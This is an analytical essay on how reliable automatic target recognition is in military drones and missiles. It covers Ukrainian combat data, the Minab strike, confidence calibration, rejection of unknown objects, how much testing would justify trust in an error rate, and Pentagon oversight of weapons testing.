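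The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using the attacks partly as a live test. In Kryzhanivska's summary, he counts roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, and argues that Russia is calibrating its optical guidance and judging the damage from videos that residents post online. Daylight suits such a test because ordinary cameras work better by day, but it also suits Russia's aim of frightening people, which Luzghin mentions too. If he is right about the test, Russia is collecting data in the conditions in which it plans to use the drones, and the drones' recognisers should improve.

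### Camouflaged vehicles and parked bombers

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets," he said in an interview published by Air Force Times. "Capture" probably means locking on. He said the reason was that the targets are camouflaged. He gave no count to support the estimate, but he had a commercial reason to give a higher one. With Aero Center's drones, an operator always gives the command to strike, which Matviyuk says is to protect civilians.

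This estimate and the ministry's 70% for Avengers can both be right, because the two systems do different jobs and a collection of drone video may contain many vehicles that are easier to see than the ones Aero Center's customers attack.

Matviyuk is more positive about recognisers in large offensives against targets without camouflage. Buildings, fuel depots and radar sites are large and fixed, so planners can give the software recent pictures and a small area to search. The task is then much like the scene matching in 1980s cruise missiles, which worked well.

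In a similar case, Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bombers on open airfields in June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb. Frontliner's *AI soldier* lists the skies over Siberian airfields among the places where Ukraine's use of military AI developed. But Dignitas Ukraine's *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?* labels a frame from the Ukrainian security service's video as the pilot's point of view, which suggests that a person was flying at least that drone.

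If software guided some of the other drones, the operation would be good evidence that software can find a chosen part of a large, stationary aircraft. It would be weak evidence that software can tell a military truck from a civilian one, because the attackers already knew what was parked at those bases. Moore's remark about tyres on wings suggests that even a bomber can become harder to recognise.

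*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that, in a test in Sweden, a drone selected a target by itself and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn. This is progress because the software chose the target. But a person who decides where a drone may look also decides which civilian objects it will never see. One success also can't establish an error rate, since a system that chose correctly only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing a single trial.

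### Combat footage and fast retraining

The best reason to expect improvement is that Ukraine has far more relevant data than the engineers of earlier recognisers did. Those engineers had to hire test ranges and foreign tanks, whereas Ukrainian drones film real Russian vehicles every day, in mud, snow and smoke and under real camouflage. In 2026 the Defence Ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, where companies can train and test military models on data close to real conditions. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of such footage.

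Hours of video are a poor measure of variety, however. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a network learns less from repeated views of one truck than from views of different trucks. Pilots also fly where they expect to find the enemy, so front-line footage probably shows fewer buses, ambulances and farm vehicles than footage of a town would. A network trained on it could detect Russian armour very well and still have a high false alarm rate among civilian traffic. Footage from Ukraine would also be less useful for training a network to work in a desert or a jungle, or against an army with different vehicles.

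Ukraine can also correct mistakes quickly. Soldiers give manufacturers feedback directly, and the ministry's Iron Range test site ran more than 550 tests of new equipment in its first year. Updates arrive within weeks, whereas the American programmes of the 1990s took years to collect a target library.

Quick updates carry a risk because reports from the front are more likely to cover missed targets than false alarms. A soldier who sees a drone fail to lock on to a tank will report it, but when a drone strikes the wrong vehicle beyond radio range, there may be nobody to report the error. Engineers can therefore improve the detection rate much faster than they learn about false alarms.

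### Why Minab was a different kind of failure

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Because the US military was using Maven and Claude, more than 120 members of Congress asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. Reports since then have mostly attributed the strike to old data.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.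 Sources who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence to create the target's coordinates.

In this account, the missile hit the place planners had chosen, and no recogniser mistook a school for a naval base in a current image. The building's correct label had changed years earlier, but the database still had the old one. The Minab strike therefore shouldn't count as evidence for or against the accuracy of image recognition.

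AI may still have contributed to the strike. Claude reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and software that turns database entries into strike plans at that speed can pass on an old error before anyone checks it. Some targeting experts think more automation could also have helped, for example by comparing each target with Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether the command carried out the optional check on the intelligence behind them.

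## Can a recogniser tell when its own judgement is unreliable?

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental recogniser that was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, engineers first tried the software on one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant, then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly above.

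This is an official's spoken account, not a published trial. It leaves out how many images the software received, what counted as a correct answer and whether 90% was an average. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology.

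The recogniser's confidence worried Simpson more than its low accuracy. If a recogniser reports low confidence when it is wrong, a weapon can hold fire or an analyst can look again. Experiments published since then suggest that software can often detect an image that is nothing like its training data. It is much less reliable when an unfamiliar object resembles a familiar one, as a civilian truck resembles a military one.

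### Where the confidence score comes from

A formula called softmax turns a network's raw scores for the types of vehicle in its library, a₁ to aₖ, into confidences:

confidence in type i = e^(aᵢ) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(aₖ)).

Suppose an image of a tank scores 5 for tank, 2 for armoured personnel carrier and 1 for howitzer. Softmax converts these scores into a 94% confidence that the object is a tank. A tractor, which isn't in the library, might score 3, 0 and −1. Each score is two points lower because the tractor is a poorer match for every type, but the confidence that it is a tank is still 94%. This is because softmax uses only the differences between the scores, and makes the confidences add up to 100% even when the object belongs to no known type.

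Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, traced this problem to the standard training objectives, which assume that no new types will appear. A common defence is to reject any object whose top confidence score falls below a threshold. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that this defence assumes unknown objects get low scores, but that some images get high ones.

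### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, testers sort a recogniser's answers into groups with similar confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers:

calibration error = Σ (images in group / all images) × |accuracy − confidence|.

For example, suppose a recogniser has an average confidence of 95% on 60 images and gets 90% of them right, and has an average confidence of 70% on another 40 and gets 60% right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. If 90% was the average confidence in the Air Force test, the calibration error there was at least 0.65.

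Low calibration error doesn't make a recogniser useful. If 30% of the objects in an area are tanks, software that gives every object a 30% chance of being a tank is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a tank from a bus.

Good calibration can also disappear when only the mix of objects changes. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of tanks and trucks, and nine in ten of the images that the software labels "tank" with 90% confidence show tanks. A tank is then nine times as likely as a truck to produce such an image. In a district with 99 trucks for every tank, the odds that such an image shows a tank are 9 to 99, or about 8%. The software still reports 90% confidence, because the tanks and trucks look the same as before.

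Engineers could correct for this if they knew the new proportions. A change in appearance is harder to correct because it changes the factor of nine itself, and engineers need labelled images from the new conditions to measure it again.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the calibration of 16 networks deteriorated when simulated cloud and other degradation were added to satellite and aerial images. On two datasets of colour images, calibration error started at about 0.02. Under heavy cloud it rose to 0.44 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Specialised training therefore made overconfidence worse. The images were optical and showed land use and similar subjects, not military targets, so the direction of the result is more relevant here than its size. The paper also reviewed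 152 papers on such specialised models and found that none reported a calibration measure.

### Correcting the confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. Engineers divide every raw score by a constant T before applying softmax, and choose T so that the confidences fit a set of labelled images. With T = 2, the confidence for the tank in the earlier example falls from 94% to 74%, but so does the confidence for the tractor, and the two remain indistinguishable. Scaling doesn't change which label scores highest, so it can lower the confidence of a wrong answer but can't correct it. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, it could not counteract the loss of calibration under shift.

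Ensembles need more computing power because engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their outputs. If the networks give similar outputs for familiar vehicles but different ones for strange vehicles, the average confidence drops for the strange vehicles, as it should. But the networks can all give the same wrong answer if they have all learned to recognise the grass rather than the vehicles.

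The evidence on ensembles is mixed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks, four of them medical, whose data included real changes such as new scanners and locations. Ensembles were among the most effective ways to improve calibration under these shifts. Lehmann and colleagues found that, in their tests, ensembles could not make up for the degradation. They had left the main part of each network unchanged and trained only small final layers, so each ensemble's members probably shared many weaknesses.

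Both studies also found that improving calibration under shift can worsen it on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues reported that this happened often. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as inputs get further from its training examples. This roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

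### Rejecting vehicles that aren't in the library

Another approach is to train the software to reject unknown vehicles. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tried this on radar images at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. A network produces a list of numbers, called features, just before it computes its raw scores. They trained their networks to produce large features for ten types of target and features close to zero for three types of confuser, meaning objects that are not targets. The software then rejected any object whose features were too small. The test also included confusers that the networks had never seen.

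Rejection was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen confuser a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen target. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

| Real images added to simulated training images | Networks averaged | Known targets given the right type | AUROC for unseen confusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43% | 82% |
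| None | 25 | 35% | 80% |
| 250 | 1 | 86% | 91% |
| 250 | 25 | 92% | 95% |

Adding a modest number of real images helped much more than the 24 extra networks. Without real images, the ensemble did worse than a single network because averaging reinforced the networks' shared mistakes.

An AUROC of 95% still allows many errors. If feature sizes for targets and confusers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that kept 95% of the targets would let through about a quarter of the confusers. In the experiment, the 25-network average with 250 real images was right only 74% of the time when confusers were included. At the threshold the engineers chose, the software labelled many unseen confusers as one of two target types. This result is still a large improvement on the recognisers of 2005, which flagged 90% of target-sized non-targets at their sensitive setting, although the two tests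 used different vehicles.

Results for ships show how much the rejection of unknown types depends on which type is missing from training. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, used radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats from two satellites. They left one type out of training at a time, then checked whether three uncertainty scores could detect it. The first was low softmax confidence. The second was how much the network's answer varied when dropout switched off random parts of it. The third was the distance between a ship's features and the average features of the nearest known type.

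| Missing type and satellite | Softmax | Dropout | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo, Gaofen-3 | 63% | 52% | 60% |
| Fishing, Gaofen-3 | 42% | 49% | 66% |
| Tanker, Gaofen-3 | 43% | 50% | 88% |
| Cargo, Sentinel-1 | 46% | 50% | 58% |
| Fishing, Sentinel-1 | 75% | 52% | 83% |
| Tanker, Sentinel-1 | 58% | 52% | 48% |

These AUROC figures are on the high side, because each is the best result from six networks. Dropout was useless throughout, perhaps because it affected only a small final layer. Softmax fell below 50% in three cases, so the networks tended to be more confident about the unknown ships than about the known ones. Distance worked best overall, but its score for tankers was 88% with one satellite and 48% with the other. A good result with one sensor is therefore weak evidence of a good result with another, even for the same type of ship.

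The study shows that unknown objects can be hard to reject when they have the same general shape as known ones. It did not test whether software can separate civilian from military objects, because all of these ships are civilian.

A system that has to find objects as well as identify them can also fail by ignoring an unfamiliar one. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual tests of object detectors hide this failure. It proposed separate tests for near, far and farther unknown objects, according to how closely they resemble the known ones. It is better for a weapon to ignore an unfamiliar ambulance than to attack it, but if the ambulance is parked beside the target, a weapon that ignores it could still hit it.

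### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image resembles the training data, whatever type of object it shows. US Navy and Air Force researchers tested one method on radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks on simulated images of ten vehicle types with heavy noise added. For each new image, they measured the distance between its features and those of the nearest reference image. They set the distance threshold so that about 1% of familiar images would count as outliers. The table gives the range of results for four networks.

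| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | Not applicable |
| Random noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The detector flagged every photograph and every image of pure noise, so it would be good at catching a broken sensor or the wrong kind of data. It was a poor guide to how accurately the networks classified vehicles. Of all the unfamiliar sets, the networks classified the clean simulated images most accurately, but the detector flagged far more of them than of the real images, which the networks classified less accurately.

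The images from 30 degrees are the closest match to the Air Force test, because the angle had changed a lot. One network got 26% of them right, and the detector flagged 88%, which would have been a useful warning. Another network got 81% right, but the detector flagged 96%. A user who saw only the warnings could not have told which network to trust. The percentages are rough because there were only 114 of these images, showing two types of vehicle.

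Images that look nothing like the training data aren't always easy to detect. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), a basic radar recogniser was worse at detecting random noise and handwritten digits than vehicles left out of its training. A version trained with examples of outliers detected both the noise and the digits almost perfectly. Engineers can apparently fix the problem for objects that look very different, as long as they think to include such examples in training.

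Some methods let the network adjust itself to new images during use, without labels. This could help with snow or a new sensor, but images of unknown objects can also influence the adjustment. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested such methods on standard photographs with added corruption. The methods struggled to recognise known types and reject unknown ones at the same time, and they only partly excluded unknown objects from their updates.

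### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible labels instead of just one, with a guarantee on how often the list will contain the right label. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

To get a 90% guarantee, engineers could set aside 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on. For each image, they would subtract the network's confidence in the correct label from 1, then sort these scores from smallest to largest. If the 90th score is 0.8, the list for a new image includes every label with at least 20% confidence. If the network gives 55% to tank, 30% to armoured personnel carrier and 15% to howitzer, the list is "tank or armoured personnel carrier".

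If the new image comes from the same population as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the correct label is on the list. This holds for any network, although a bad one will produce long lists.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) states the condition for this guarantee as exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and test images carries no information. Images from a new sensor or a new war break this condition. In a case like the Air Force test, where a wrong label gets 90% confidence, the correct label gets at most 10% and drops off the list. Only the wrong label remains, so the list looks as certain as it can.

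The guarantee also fails when targets are of unknown types, because standard methods assume a complete list of possible labels, as *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) explains. If 20% of the vehicles in an area are of types missing from the library, lists drawn from the library can include the correct type for at most 80% of the vehicles. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) extends the approach to radar recognition with unknown targets, using a small number of real images for training and calibration. Such a method still needs calibration images that resemble those it will be used on.

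The basic guarantee also holds only on average across all objects. Suppose nine in ten calibration images show military vehicles and the rest show civilian ones. If the lists are right for 95% of the military vehicles, they could be right for only 45% of the civilian vehicles and still reach 90% overall.

A list of possible labels can represent a classifier's uncertainty more accurately than a single label. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes a classifier that can output "bomber or civilian airliner" until more evidence arrives. This protects the airliner only if the weapon's rules require it to wait for that evidence.

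### What abstention costs

The best argument for using recognisers despite distribution shift is that they need not be accurate everywhere if they abstain whenever they are likely to be wrong. Abstention works in some settings. Rabie (2026), in *ELC*, classified simulated radar pulses buried in noise a hundred times as powerful as the signal. Discarding the most uncertain answers raised recall, the share of each type that the software identified, by up to 46%. Noise is a favourable case for abstention because it tends to make all the possible answers look similar.

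A recogniser that abstains when it is unsure withholds correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) gives an example from biology, where software identified the contents of virus particles. Abstaining on about a third of the cases cut the error rate from 16.8% of all cases to 6.9% of those the software still answered. This avoided 37 mistakes but also withheld 70 correct answers.

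The trade-off was worse for radar images of vehicles. The most accurate of the four networks in the Navy and Air Force experiment correctly classified 87% of the real images at similar angles. If it had abstained on every outlier, its error rate would have fallen from 12.8% to 8.3%, but it would have lost 336 correct answers to avoid 96 mistakes. At 30 degrees it would have abstained on 109 of the 114 images, although it classified about 80% of those correctly. An analyst could review the images it abstained on, but a weapon out of radio contact would have to let those targets go.

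Whether abstaining improves safety depends on which answers the rule discards. In the earlier example of 10 targets and 50 civilian vehicles, the sensitive setting flagged 9 targets and 25 civilian vehicles. The next table applies different abstention rules to those 34 objects, leaving out false alarms from clutter. The shares in the table are invented.

| Share of flags discarded | Targets still flagged | Civilian vehicles still flagged | Precision |
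|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 25 | 26% |
| 20% of targets, 80% of civilian vehicles | 7.2 | 5 | 59% |
| 20% of both | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
| 40% of targets, 20% of civilian vehicles | 5.4 | 20 | 21% |

Abstention multiplies the ratio of true to false flags by

(1 − share of true flags discarded) / (1 − share of false flags discarded).

Discarding low-confidence flags raises precision only if it removes a larger share of the false flags than of the true ones. In the third row, confidence is unrelated to whether a flag is correct, so the weapon misses more targets and each remaining flag is as likely to be wrong as before. In the last row, the software is more confident about unknown objects than about known ones, as happened with the softmax scores for some of the ships.

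Abstention did fail in this way in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks' confidence stayed so high that a rule based on it would have accepted almost every answer. In the Air Force test, any threshold below 90% would also have accepted almost every answer, if all the confidences were close to 90%. A threshold of 95% would have blocked the wrong answers, but nobody would have known to choose it before seeing the new data. It could also have blocked many correct answers under the original conditions.

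An enemy can also exploit abstention. If a weapon does not attack anything that looks unfamiliar, an enemy can protect a truck by painting it strangely, without disguising it as something else.

Abstention is more dependable when it relies on facts that don't come from the network. The Air Force engineers knew that they had changed the sensor and the angle, so a rule that compared these with the training conditions would have stopped the recogniser regardless of its confidence. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* proposes an angle check for incomplete libraries that works the same way. (The study recorded the names its network gave to vehicles but not the confidence scores, so it can't show whether low confidence would have given a warning.) But these rules can check only recorded conditions, such as the sensor, angle, place and season, so they would miss an unfamiliar civilian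 truck seen by the usual sensor from the usual angle.

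## How much testing would justify trust in an error rate?

A recogniser that makes no mistakes in 299 independent trials very likely has an error rate below 1%, but only in conditions like those of the trials. Testing every combination of a few angles, terrains, kinds of weather, types of camouflage and sensors separately could take more than 100,000 trials. Testers can run far fewer if they make assumptions about the combinations they skip, but the record gives reasons to doubt most of those assumptions.

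### Counting error-free trials

Suppose a recogniser makes a mistake with probability p on each trial, and one trial has no influence on the next. It gets through n trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that probability falls just below 5% at 299 trials. A tester who demands a perfect score on 299 trials will therefore pass a recogniser with an error rate of 1% or more less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to have 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general,

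n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

An error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials.

A perfect score is a strict requirement, because even a recogniser with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 trials. Testers can allow one mistake if they run 473 trials, or two if they run 628, but they have to choose the rule before they see the results.

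Small trials cannot rule out fairly high error rates. The RAF fired 22 Brimstones and one missed, which is compatible at the same confidence with a miss rate of almost 20%. For false alarms, the sample size is the area searched. Lincoln Laboratory recorded three false alarms in 30 square kilometres, a rate of 0.1 per square kilometre, but the true rate could have been as high as 0.26. To show that a search weapon makes fewer than one false attack per 1,000 square kilometres, testers would have to fly it over about 3,000 square kilometres of representative ground without a false attack.

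Each kind of mistake also needs its own trials. A perfect score on 299 tanks is no evidence about civilian trucks.

### When 299 images are not 299 trials

The formula requires independent trials, and images of the same vehicle are not independent. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, count 17,096 target images in the public MSTAR collection, but these show only 23 individual objects, imaged by one radar system at two sites. For several types, the collection happens to have exactly 299 images taken at 17 degrees, all of one vehicle. A perfect score on them would be much stronger evidence that a system can recognize that vehicle than that it can recognize others of its type.

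A standard correction in statistics estimates how many independent trials a set of related images is worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of images, m is the number of images per vehicle, and r is the correlation between mistakes on images of the same vehicle. With 2,000 images of ten vehicles and a correlation of only 0.1, the images are worth about 96 independent trials. Lincoln Laboratory's very different results for its two test T-72s suggest that the correlation can matter.

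The problem is worse when the same vehicle appears in both training and test images. This happens for eight of the ten vehicle types in the usual MSTAR test, because the public collection has only one vehicle of each. Suppose nine in ten test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a recogniser gets 99% of those right but only 60% of the others. It will score 95% on the test, but only 60% on vehicles that were not in the training set. Testers can prevent this by assigning whole vehicles, sites and days to either training or testing, instead of dividing the images at random.

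Testers also have to keep the test images away from the developers. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) reports that MSTAR had regular independent evaluations over three years, and the Air Force's 2005 figures came from withheld images. But withholding becomes less effective each time a developer returns for another test. If ten versions of a recogniser all have a true error rate of 1%, and each gets 299 fresh trials, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get a perfect score by luck. If all ten are tested on the same images, the developer can also learn from the earlier failures.

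Information can leak through the image files. In 2003 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released AdaptSAPS, a set of test problems whose file headers omitted details that a recogniser would not have in the field. Its designers also told researchers not to use the recorded site, time or coordinates, because anyone who knew how the MSTAR images had been collected could infer a lot from them.

### How far is the test from the training?

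MSTAR's evaluators described how far a test departed from the training images by sorting conditions into three groups: the target, the sensor and the surroundings. A test T-72 might be a different tank from the one in training, a different version, or the same version with fuel drums or an open hatch. This scheme listed the differences without measuring how far each one took a test from the training images, so the evaluators couldn't use it to predict which would cause the most trouble.

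Dudgeon recommended in 1998 that the field adopt a standard series of problems of increasing complexity, and AdaptSAPS came close to one. The recogniser starts with 72 training images of a single T-72 and 72 of easy natural clutter, then goes through ten "missions" of 120 images each. The first mission is similar to the training data. Later ones change the share of targets, introduce other versions of the T-72 and other vehicles, and replace the easy clutter with small buildings and parked vehicles.

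Even the hardest AdaptSAPS mission has only about 36 images of confusers, showing a truck, a bulldozer and a metal test object. A recogniser that rejected all 36 could still have an error rate as high as 8% on such images, at 95% confidence. Three objects are also a poor sample of what is on the roads, and none of the missions uses a depression angle above 17 degrees. AdaptSAPS was useful for comparing research methods, but a good score on it would not have been enough to approve a weapon.

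### Testing 360 combinations

Suppose planners expect a recogniser to work at 4 viewing angles, on 5 kinds of terrain, in 3 kinds of weather, against 3 states of camouflage and with 2 versions of the sensor. That makes 360 combinations. Testing each one separately with 299 error-free trials takes 107,640 trials.

Even this would not give 95% confidence in all 360 results at once. If the true error rate were 1% in every combination, about 18 would still get perfect scores by chance. Reaching 95% confidence across the whole set takes 884 trials per combination, or 318,240 in all.

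A much smaller plan is to draw 299 trials at random from the conditions of use, which is enough to show that the *average* error rate is below 1%. But planners would need to know how often each combination will occur in a future war. If all 360 were equally common, a random sample of 299 would miss about 157 of them. The recogniser could also fail every time in three combinations, which an enemy could exploit, and still have an average error rate of 0.8%.

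### Getting by with fewer trials

Testers can choose a smaller set of combinations, and run 299 trials on each.

| What testers try | Combinations | Trials | What has to be true of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 360 | 107,640 | Nothing, if the list is complete |
| Every pair of conditions at least once | 20 | 5,980 | No failure depends on three conditions together |
| A baseline, then one change at a time | 13 | 3,887 | Each change has the same effect whatever the other conditions |
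| The worst combination | 1 | 299 | Testers know which one is worst |

The assumption in the third row is clearly wrong for some kinds of camouflage. For example, a test of striped paint with an ordinary camera doesn't predict the result with a thermal one. The second plan would reveal such differences because it tests every kind of camouflage with every sensor. It could still miss a failure that occurs only when a painted truck stands in snow and the camera looks down steeply.

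Testers can also pool similar conditions, treating them as one. Grouping the original five terrain types into two would leave 144 combinations and require 43,056 trials. This is reasonable if error rates are about the same within each group. The ATRNet-STAR results suggest that pooling two radar bands is much safer than pooling a city with open ground.

**Simulation.** A computer can generate millions of images of tanks in snow, but a low error rate on them justifies trust only if the recogniser makes mistakes equally often on real images. In the simulated infrared scenes that Ratches reviewed, the false alarm rates did not match those on real scenes. Simulation is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. If a recogniser fails on simulated snow, testers know to focus their real trials on snow, but if it succeeds, they still need to confirm the result in real conditions.

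**Reweighting old data.** Suppose an old test has 1,000 images, of which 50 show snow, and the recogniser got 2% of the clear images and 20% of the snowy ones wrong. Its overall error rate was 2.9%. For a campaign in which half the days have snow, the estimate becomes

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The new estimate is more relevant but less certain, because half its weight comes from 50 images. The 1,000 old images give about as much precision as 190 drawn in the right proportions. The method also depends on snow in the old images looking like snow in the new place. It can't account for a condition missing from the old test, such as bombers with tyres on their wings.

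**Testing under the worst conditions** best matches an enemy who looks for weaknesses, and 299 trials would be enough if testers could identify the worst case. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box show why that is difficult. Giving a hostile team time to experiment is probably the best way to search for the worst case, though the team may not find everything an enemy would.

A recogniser needs monitoring after deployment because real use includes conditions that testers did not anticipate. AdaptSAPS simulated this monitoring by giving the recogniser the correct answer after each image, so that it could adapt, and by scoring each quarter of a mission separately to see whether it improved. Wise and colleagues assumed that human analysts would supply those answers without error, but acknowledged that real analysts would make mistakes.

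Unreported mistakes are a bigger difficulty for weapons. If users learn of only one mistake in five, they need about 1,500 uses without a reported mistake to show that the error rate is below 1%. A recogniser with an error rate of exactly 1% would make about 15 mistakes over that many uses, and each could be a strike on a civilian vehicle.

### What the Pentagon requires

In 2005, Dougherty's panel recommended independent certification of recognisers, including those that only assist a person. The panel's model was the Central Inertial Guidance Test Facility at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, which tested and certified inertial navigation systems. A similar centre for recognisers would apply the same criteria to every product and keep the expertise in one place.

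The comparison with navigation is limited because an inertial system's errors come mostly from the instrument and its motion, which a laboratory can reproduce, while a recogniser's errors depend on what is on the ground and how an enemy alters it. A certificate would therefore have to list the conditions it covers, and somebody would have to keep collecting images as those conditions changed. The panel wanted steady funding for such collections because the Air Force had tended to fund them intermittently, usually when it was developing a particular sensor.

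In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires realistic developmental and operational testing, and says weapons should work as expected in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help with these decisions, but no major new limits.

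The directive requires the right kind of test, one that covers enemy behaviour as well as weather and terrain. But it sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. Two programmes could comply after very different amounts of testing, so a commander can't infer from approval alone what error rate to expect.

Much therefore depends on the testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer people to check their work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees the testing of major weapons, to cut staff and drop redundant work. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in the test office's main divisions before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the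 same audit, puts the earlier total at 126. The test office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

The order said the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year, and GAO found that it had streamlined some processes. But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. For about two months, they had no access to the central store of test data because a contractor had been lost, and anyone reweighting old results for a new war would need that data.

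New weapons can also bypass much of this oversight. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route. GAO raised the possibility that the armed services were using such routes to avoid operational testing. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that a separate office, which oversees the military's responsible use of AI, had filled three of its ten posts by the same month.

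None of these figures is specific to ATR. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cuts make it less likely that an independent expert will notice when those tests leave something out. The public is also less likely to notice, because the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

### What happens after an update?

An error rate applies only to the software version and sensor that were tested. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after changes to a weapon, including regression tests to check that what worked before still works. It also requires a new senior review if the weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the approved version. Retraining a network changes all its answers slightly, so someone has to decide when the changes are substantial enough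 to need a new review.

Starting again each time would be slow. An army that updated its recogniser every week would need 15,548 error-free trials a year just to keep renewing the 1% limit for one set of conditions. Comparing the old and new versions on the same images is cheaper. Where they give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of images on which the versions disagree.

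Testers can count disagreements between the old and new versions without labelling the images, so they can use fresh footage from the front. If the two versions agree on every one of 2,995 independent images, the update has very likely raised the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points in those conditions. An update meant to recognise newly painted trucks should cause some disagreements, and testers can label just those images to see which version was right. The test images should include plenty of civilian traffic, where a mistake by the new version would do the most harm.

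This shortcut works only if the old error rate was right for the same conditions. It doesn't work for a new sensor, because the stored images come from the old one. Testers then have to collect new images, as they did in the programme whose production sensor made its target library less useful. Dougherty noted that programmes did not always budget for updating their libraries, so a weapon could keep its approval while the evidence behind it went out of date.

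Approval may also miss changes outside the weapon. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, an update to a targeting program on a server would need scrutiny even if the missile it directs stayed the same. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also ordered an annual review of the directive. These reviews can keep definitions current, but a recogniser that engineers retrain weekly would go through about 50 versions between reviews.

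## Do people tell targets apart better, and does their supervision help?

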